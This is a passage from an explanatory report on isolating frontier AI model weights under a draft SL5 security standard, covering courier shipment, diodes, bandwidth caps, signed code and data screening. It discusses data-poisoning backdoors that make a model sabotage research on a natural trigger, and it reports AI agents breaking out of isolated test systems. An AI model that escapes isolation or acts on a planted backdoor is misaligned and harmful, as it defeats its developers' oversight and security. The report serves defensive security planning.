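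Filling and emptying the drives lowers the average transfer rate. A petabyte fits on 34 drives of 30 terabytes each. If all the drives run in parallel at 5 gigabytes per second each, filling them takes 100 minutes, emptying them takes another 100, and the average falls to 81 Gbps. If the receiving site then passes the data through a 10 Gbps diode, that step takes more than nine days and the average falls to about 9 Gbps. A 100 Gbps diode would take 22 hours.

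Few shipments would be as large as a petabyte, which holds 1,000 copies of the example model or about 70 full checkpoints. One copy of the model fits on one drive and crosses a 10 Gbps diode in 13 minutes.

When weights are shipped on disks, the number of deliveries matters more than the volume of data. A developer who sends new weights to 20 sites every week makes 1,040 deliveries a year. If one delivery in 1,000 went missing, the chance of losing at least one disk in a year would be 65%. The encryption therefore has to protect the weights even if a thief gets the disk.

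### One shipment, from approval to the shredder

The draft SL5 Standard gives no procedure for a shipment, but its other controls suggest how one might work:

1. Two authorised people sign an order that names the model version, the destination and the number of copies. The draft already requires two approvals for critical operations on protected models.
2. The destination's hardware supplies a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data but which cannot decrypt it. The matching private key never leaves that hardware.
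3. A dedicated export device generates a random 256-bit key and encrypts the weights with it. The device then encrypts this key with the destination's public key, writes everything to a new disk, signs a hash of the file and erases the random key.
4. Two people travel with the disk in a sealed case that neither can open alone.
5. Staff at the destination check the seals and connect the disk to a reader outside the enclave. The reader sends the encrypted file through an inward diode, so any malware in the disk's own firmware stays outside.
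6. The receiving side checks the signature and the hash. Its protected hardware decrypts the weights, and staff run a few prompts with known answers to confirm that the right model has arrived.
7. Two people shred the disk and record its serial number. Overwriting it is not enough, because solid-state drives keep spare storage that ordinary commands can't reach.

The second step is the easiest to subvert without being noticed. If a thief can replace the destination's public key with their own, the export device will encrypt the weights so that the thief can decrypt them. Thiergart and colleagues want AI processors to carry an identity key from the factory and to store keys where the rest of the server cannot read them. A factory identity proves that the processor is genuine, but a thief could buy a genuine processor too. The exporting staff therefore also need a list of the processors installed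 at each site, which they should receive by a separate route.

Locking the weights to particular processors makes repairs harder, because a replacement processor cannot decrypt the file. The developer could instead lock the weights to a few hardened key-storage devices at the site, which would release the decryption key only to approved processors.

Such processors are a form of confidential computing, which protects data while a computer works on it. According to the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), RAND strongly recommended them in 2024 for models that need SL4 or SL5, when they are available. Vendors don't claim that commercial designs resist physical attack, so every serving site also needs guards and locks as good as those at the training site.

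A compromised export device could also encrypt the weights with a key that the thief already knows, and the disk would look normal. An outbound cap wouldn't stop malware from leaking a key either, because a key is so small. The developer could reduce this risk by encrypting the file twice, using simple devices from two makers that never share their keys with another machine.

The developer could also withhold the decryption key until the disk arrives. The enclave would keep the key in protected hardware and send it, encrypted, through the capped outward path once the destination had confirmed delivery. Anyone who stole the disk in transit would have the encrypted weights but not the key, which would still be in the enclave.

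Spare space on the disk is an easily overlooked risk because it can hold unauthorized files. A 30-terabyte drive carrying the example model has room for 29 more models of the same size, and nobody can inspect an encrypted disk for extra files. The export device should accept only the files in the signed order, and the disk should be no larger than those files require.

### The briefcases at Los Alamos

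At least one frontier developer has delivered weights by hand. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share it.

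Keating (2026) reports in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. The laboratory later moved Venado to a secure network so that they could use it for weapons work.

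Keating says Venado moved to a classified network in August 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3 after making the move "earlier this year". Both accounts could be right if the move took place early in August.

Keating doesn't report whether OpenAI encrypted the weights, how large they were, what kind of storage held them or what happened to it afterwards. The number of briefcases is weak evidence of the model's size, because they might have held spare copies, or files and keys that OpenAI wanted to keep apart. The delivery shows that a developer and a government laboratory found couriers practical for one model at one site, but not that the method would withstand an attack by a determined state.

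A laboratory that keeps the same model for months needs few deliveries of weights. The inference data centers that RAND proposes, which have fixed software and limited connectivity, probably need few as well. A commercial service might want new weights every week, which couriers could still manage. But frequent updates can also make servers repeat work. The system in the Laguna report clears its inference servers' caches whenever new weights arrive, so that one conversation never mixes results from two versions. The servers would then have to process a customer's long document again after every update.

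### Reinforcement learning needs new weights at every step

Couriers are far too slow for reinforcement learning, because the machines that generate a model's attempts need new weights after each training step. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) measures these updates for a model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each update sends about 260 gigabytes of weights from the trainer to six copies of the inference software, which run on 24 GPUs. The network delivers the data to each receiving machine in about 0.7 seconds, but a complete update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the software also has to gather, convert and load the weights. No new attempts are generated during the update.

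Trained weights must be converted before deployment because training and inference software divide a model among GPUs differently, as *WeightBridge* (2026) explains. The two may also store the same weights in different forms. Weights shipped by disk need conversion too. Nobody can rearrange an encrypted file, so either the exporting site converts the weights before encrypting them or the destination converts them after decryption.

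Larger models can update even faster. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports updates in 1.3 seconds for models of up to 1 trillion parameters, from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs. Older software can take tens to hundreds of seconds because it gathers all the weights on one GPU, whose network connection limits the speed. With the newer method, each training GPU sends its share of the weights directly to the GPUs that need them, following a plan made in advance. A single link between two buildings would limit the speed again. Sending even one 8-bit copy of the example model in 1.3 seconds requires about 6,200 Gbps, or 62 links of 100 Gbps each.

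The table shows how long updates of these sizes would take to cross a boundary.

| Update | Size | Reported time within a cluster | At 10 Gbps | At 100 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in *FlashNext-RL* | 260 GB | 15–18 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 8 months |
| Example model, all weights | 1 TB | 1.3 seconds for a model of similar size, in *fabric-lib* | 13 minutes | 2.5 years |
| Example model, changed weights only | 10 GB (est.) | – | 8 seconds | 9 days |

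The last row uses the hundredfold reduction in data sent that is claimed in *SparseRL-Sync*. Sending only the changed weights accounts for a factor of 32 to 54, and lossless compression accounts for the rest.

Smaller updates still take time to prepare and apply. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) also sends only the changes, and it updated Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, in about 12 seconds. Two other methods took 59 to 89 seconds. All the tests ran inside one cluster with no slow link, so most of the 12 seconds went to local work that a faster connection between sites wouldn't remove.

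A path with enough bandwidth for compressed updates also has enough for a thief to steal the model. If the enclave sends out 10 gigabytes per step, a thief who takes over the path can send out the whole example model in 100 steps, or about ten hours at the 366 seconds per step that Gao and colleagues measured at Alibaba. At that pace, the path would need 220 Mbps, which is 2,200 times a 100 kbps cap.

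Inference machines can also keep working with older weights while an update is in transit. *WeightBridge* describes this as a trade-off, because the GPUs stay busy but the model learns from attempts by an outdated version of itself. With one courier a day and 366-second steps, the weights would be up to 236 steps old. For a developer who follows the draft SL5 Standard, the practical solution is to keep the trainer and the machines that generate attempts in the same enclave.

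### Training one model at several sites

Some developers may want to train across several data centers because no single site has enough power. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may be infeasible under their rules, or may require methods very different from today's. They speculate that, for example, several sites could run reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

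The example model's 2 terabytes of gradients would be easy to carry, since they fit on a single disk and average 185 Mbps over a day. The problem is the long interval between exchanges. Sites that combine gradients once a day, instead of at every step, would each take 236 steps alone at Alibaba's pace, or 10,800 at the eight seconds per step of ByteDance's text model. Their copies of the model would diverge, and merging them would not be equivalent to training together. The draft cites no experiment showing that a frontier model would still learn well this way.

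The exchange would also create many more chances for theft and sabotage. If four sites each sent a disk to the other three every day, they would make 4,380 deliveries a year. Sending everything through one central site would halve that number, but the merged result would arrive one trip later. An attacker who controlled one site could also send harmful gradients to the others, and no guard can determine from the values alone whether a gradient is legitimate.

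If long links prove safe enough, the developer could keep the ordinary method of exchanging gradients at every step. At eight seconds per step, this would take about 2,000 Gbps, or 20 links of 100 Gbps. With two encryptors at each end of every link, the developer would need 80 encryptors, all running at full speed.

A developer who must rely on couriers would do better to divide the work between sites by project. One site could train the base model and ship a finished copy to a second site, which would do all the reinforcement learning. Each handover would then need one delivery, and no training step would wait for a disk to arrive.

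## Could frontier research be done behind such a boundary?

A developer who trains a model entirely in one enclave avoids most shipments of weights, but the people who design the experiments still work outside. Existing links are fast enough for their code and results. The harder problem is how long tests, reviews and signatures take, and how often a researcher has to wait for them.

### Only tested and signed code

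Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code in a Weight Enclave and ban interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a few lines, looks at the result and types a few more. Much machine-learning research happens this way, so the ban probably changes daily work more than any limit on bandwidth does.

The draft SL5 Standard also requires the AI processors to check signatures on all the code they run, including the small compiled programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two arrays. An attacker who controls the server could still leak data by combining approved operations that are harmless on their own. Thiergart and colleagues suggest either having the processor's firmware accept only approved sequences of operations, or merging several operations into one program and verifying it as a whole. Both would slow down researchers who invent new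 model designs, because a new design often changes which operations run and in what order.

The rules are looser in the wider SL5 Network, where staff can build prototypes and AI models can run experiments without full human review of the code. An experiment that needs the protected weights has to either go through approval or send its requests to the model across the boundary.

A developer can reduce the number of approvals by signing flexible programs. If a signed training program reads its learning rate and batch size from a settings file, a researcher can try 100 combinations without a new signature, and the guard only has to check that each value is within an allowed range. The settings must stay simple, because unsigned code could enter through them if they could describe arbitrary calculations.

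### A researcher's week

Suppose a researcher in an office on the SL5 Network wants to test a new training method on the protected model. The enclave has a 10 Gbps inward diode and a 100 kbps outbound cap. The draft sets no time limits for testing, review or signing, so the total delays in the table are estimates.

| Day and task | What crosses the enclave boundary | Transfer time | Total delay (est.) |
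|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: new code | 100 KB of signed code, in | Under a millisecond | An hour to a day |
| Tuesday: training run | Settings in, averaged metrics out | Milliseconds | About a minute |
| Wednesday: failed job | 1 MB of logs out, a signed fix in | 80 seconds | Several hours |
| Thursday: interpretability study | A signed analysis in, 20 KB of results out | 2 seconds | Minutes with an approved tool, up to a day with a new one |
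| Friday: report | 500 KB, out | 40 seconds | Up to a day, or longer if it leaves the SL5 Network |

Approval delays matter most when code changes often. The ByteDance job described earlier may have needed 16 code changes in 21 hours. If work had stopped for each approval, a ten-minute wait per change would have added 2 hours and 40 minutes, and a one-hour wait would have added 16 hours. With one-hour waits, the job's 4,864 GPUs would have sat idle for a total of about 78,000 GPU-hours, unless other jobs could use them.

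On Tuesday the boundary hardly matters, because the researcher can watch the averaged metrics almost live.

On Wednesday the training loss jumps overnight. Software inside the enclave can reload the last checkpoint without anything crossing the boundary. Finding the cause takes longer because the researcher can't open a debugger in the enclave, so each new question needs either an approved diagnostic tool or a newly signed one. Ten questions at an hour each would take more than a working day. The draft doesn't forbid reading logs on a screen inside the enclave, so read-only terminals with approved software could help.

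If the failure might be sabotage, somebody also has to decide whether to stop the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates such decisions. Stopping 20,000 GPUs for a day wastes 480,000 GPU-hours, or nearly $1 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. That puts pressure on managers to restart before anyone has found the cause.

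Thursday's work suffers most from the ban on interactive coding, because interpretability researchers often decide what to examine next from what they just saw. They could explore a smaller model on the wider network first, then send in a finished analysis to run on the large, protected model, but what they find in the small model may not hold for the large one. A signed tool with a menu of operations, such as choosing a layer and comparing its activations on two texts, would allow faster work inside the enclave, but only for the operations on the menu.

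Friday's report reaches colleagues on the SL5 Network after one crossing, but discussing it with them may be harder. Thiergart and colleagues place every access point to the network in a Red Zone, a hardened area without windows, wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Taken literally, the draft also requires every researcher working there to have the highest of its five clearance levels or a constant escort who has it.

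### How outside data gets in

If the researcher also needs a new dataset or open-source library, it has to wait in the staging area until automated screening clears it. The screening covers text, code, images, audio, video and configuration files, whatever their intended use. Data that fails goes into quarantine.

The draft's overview seems to require human review of everything, but the detailed rule requires it only for quarantined items, including those the software couldn't process or classify clearly. Reviewers may check only a sample.

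A 200-gigabyte text dataset takes under three minutes to cross a 10 Gbps link, but it contains about 40 million documents of 5 kilobytes each. If the screening software wrongly flags one in 1,000, it quarantines 40,000 harmless documents. One person reading a document a minute would need about four months of full-time work to clear them. The developer could instead check a sample of them and discard the rest, since losing a thousandth of the text hardly matters. This doesn't work for a software library, which may be useless without a single flagged file.

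Agents that learn to use websites can train on a stored copy of the web. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI built an "offline world" of cached pages for this purpose in 2026. The company considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. An enclave's owner could screen such a copy once before agents use it, but would have to screen new pages as the copy went out of date.

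### Why poisoned data is harder to find than malware

Malware has to make a computer do something, so a scanner can look for known code or run a suspicious program in a closed environment and watch it. Poisoned text does nothing until a model trains on it, and even then its effect may appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The equivalent of running the program would be to train a model on the text and try every possible trigger, which nobody can do.

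Each poisoned document may also look harmless by itself, because a backdoor can come from a pattern across many documents, such as an unusual phrase that always precedes a certain kind of answer.

The attacker may need very few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Gibberish is a simple effect, and these models are much smaller than the example model, so the experiments don't show how many documents a subtler backdoor in a frontier model would need.

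In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, with 1,000 tokens per document, 250 poisoned documents are one in 60 million. A detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would also flag 15 million clean documents. If it caught 99% of the poisoned documents, only two or three would get through, which might defeat the attack. But the attacker could plant 25,000, still fewer than two in a million, or test documents against similar detectors and plant only those that pass.

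Thiergart and colleagues list reliable detection among their main unsolved questions. They require developers to invest in better detectors and to record which version screened each piece of data, so that developers can rescan it later. If a rescan finds poison in data a model has already trained on, the developer may have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

Isolation limits the damage somewhat. A backdoored model in the enclave still can't send its weights out faster than the cap allows, and an outside attacker also has to get the trigger through the screening. However, the trigger could be something that occurs naturally, such as a date or the name of a common library. The model could then sabotage research without receiving any message from outside.

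### Three ways to divide the work

| Layout | What crosses the boundary | What slows down | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works inside | Data and software in, finished results out | Contact with the outside world | Weights, to insiders or malware at any desk; ideas, through people |
| Only jobs that touch the weights are inside | Signed code and requests in; metrics, answers and reports out | Debugging and interpretability | Ideas and code, to insiders on the wider SL5 Network |
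| A lower-security research site sends finished designs inward | Designs, code and data in, brief results out | Learning how a design behaves at full scale | Ideas, code and smaller models at the research site; training runs, to sabotage hidden in a design |

If everyone works inside, a researcher can debug a failed job or study activations without waiting for a transfer, but many more people can reach the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one of 1,000 employees would try is about 10%. An inner boundary that limited access to 50 people would reduce it to 0.5%. Having everyone inside also requires staff to work near the weights or connect to them over long links. Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, thought it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to data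 centers in the desert (*Security*, 2025 talk).

The draft SL5 Standard uses the second layout, which lets staff work from city offices. Ideas and code are less protected than the weights but still sit behind the outer boundary. The layout depends on fast approvals because signed code may have to enter many times a day.

In the third layout, researchers use ordinary offices, the internet and small models, and a separate team trains the large model in the enclave. Suppose the researchers hand over a design with 50,000 lines of new code. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour needs 167 hours to check it. If two people have to read each line, ten pairs working in parallel can finish in about two working days. That delay is acceptable for a monthly handover but not for hourly changes.

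Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this split some support. They define separate security levels for weights and algorithmic insights, and suggest that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. The split makes less sense for a developer whose lead comes mainly from its methods, because a thief could steal those methods from the less protected site.

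Methods that work in small models may also fail in large ones, and the designers would find out late and in little detail. The layout is especially unsuited to the draft's main use case. If the most capable model does much of the research, it does so inside the enclave, and the designers can consult it only through the slow outward path.

### Ideas leave with people

Limiting bandwidth cannot contain ideas in any of these layouts, because any channel useful for research can carry ideas out. People can also take ideas out without using a channel that a guard inspects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights, including drawing them out in conversation, hiring former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 specialists they consulted consistently treated spying through people as the greatest concern.

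Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization their main defence, which means giving each person only the part of the research they need. At level 4, developers would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, restrict foreign travel and allow remote work only from approved locations. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on protected insights would end, and staff might live on site. These rules would hurt research in particular, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

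A stolen idea is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief needs computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The idea may also lose its value within weeks if others discover it independently. But a good training method can improve every later model the thief builds, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

### What delay costs

Thiergart, who does not oppose strict security, also made a case for speed in the same talk. She argued that the extreme compartmentalization common in US government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She considered government clearances too slow for the industry and noted that many technical staff, some perhaps irreplaceable, are not US citizens.

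Small delays add up because each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a cycle from idea to result takes two working days and the boundary adds half a day. In a year of 250 working days, a researcher then completes 100 cycles instead of 125, a fifth fewer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that computing needs halve every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. If a fifth fewer cycles meant a fifth less progress, the gain would be 3^0.8, or about 2.4-fold. After a year, the isolated developer would need about 25% more computing than an equally good rival to reach the same performance. Researchers can work on several projects while they wait, so the real loss might be smaller.

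Strict rules can also weaken security if people work around them. A researcher who has to wait a day to test a two-line change may be tempted to hide several experiments in one approved program or to discuss the problem on a personal phone. Some of the best researchers may leave for a company with fewer restrictions and take their knowledge with them.

### What theft and sabotage cost

Speed is worth less if rivals can steal the results. In the example above, the isolated developer falls about two and a half months behind in a year. If a spy copied a faster developer's methods every three months, a rival able to use them would never be much more than three months behind, however quickly the developer worked. A boundary that reduced such theft could therefore preserve more of a developer's lead than its delays would lose, though the outbound cap would do little to reduce the theft.

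Sabotage can slow research too. Thiergart argued that it could waste resources and gradually make models worse without anyone noticing. She expected the incentive for it to grow as AI takes over more AI research, because a developer who lost days or weeks at that stage might never catch up. Signing code and staging data take time, but they are partly defences against sabotage, so some of that time protects the pace of research.

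The models may also test the boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of software-isolated test systems. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports experts' views that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the most capable models. OpenAI then reduced its training systems' outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying its own testing agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". Metrics and logs only need to travel one way, so they are good candidates for a diode.

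OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October 2026 without internet access. This is the best evidence so far that a leading developer can accept part of such a boundary, but it is only days old and rests on the company's own account. The restriction limits what models can reach during training, but doesn't require staff to work in sealed rooms or wait for signatures.

Waiting until the threat is urgent could make isolation more disruptive. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a chief information security officer, warns that engineers would then have to use whatever solution the company could build quickly. A developer that starts early can find out which diagnostic tools its researchers need and shorten approval times while mistakes still have minor consequences.

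According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the specialists in RAND's study of insights disagreed mainly about whether protecting a particular company's ideas was worth the disruption. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be burdensome, and those who stressed the burden generally accepted the need for protection. For protecting weights, the second layout looks like the best compromise if most approvals take minutes, because it applies the strictest rules only to the jobs that need them. A developer that also wants to keep its ideas from a capable state would have to restrict its staff much more severely.
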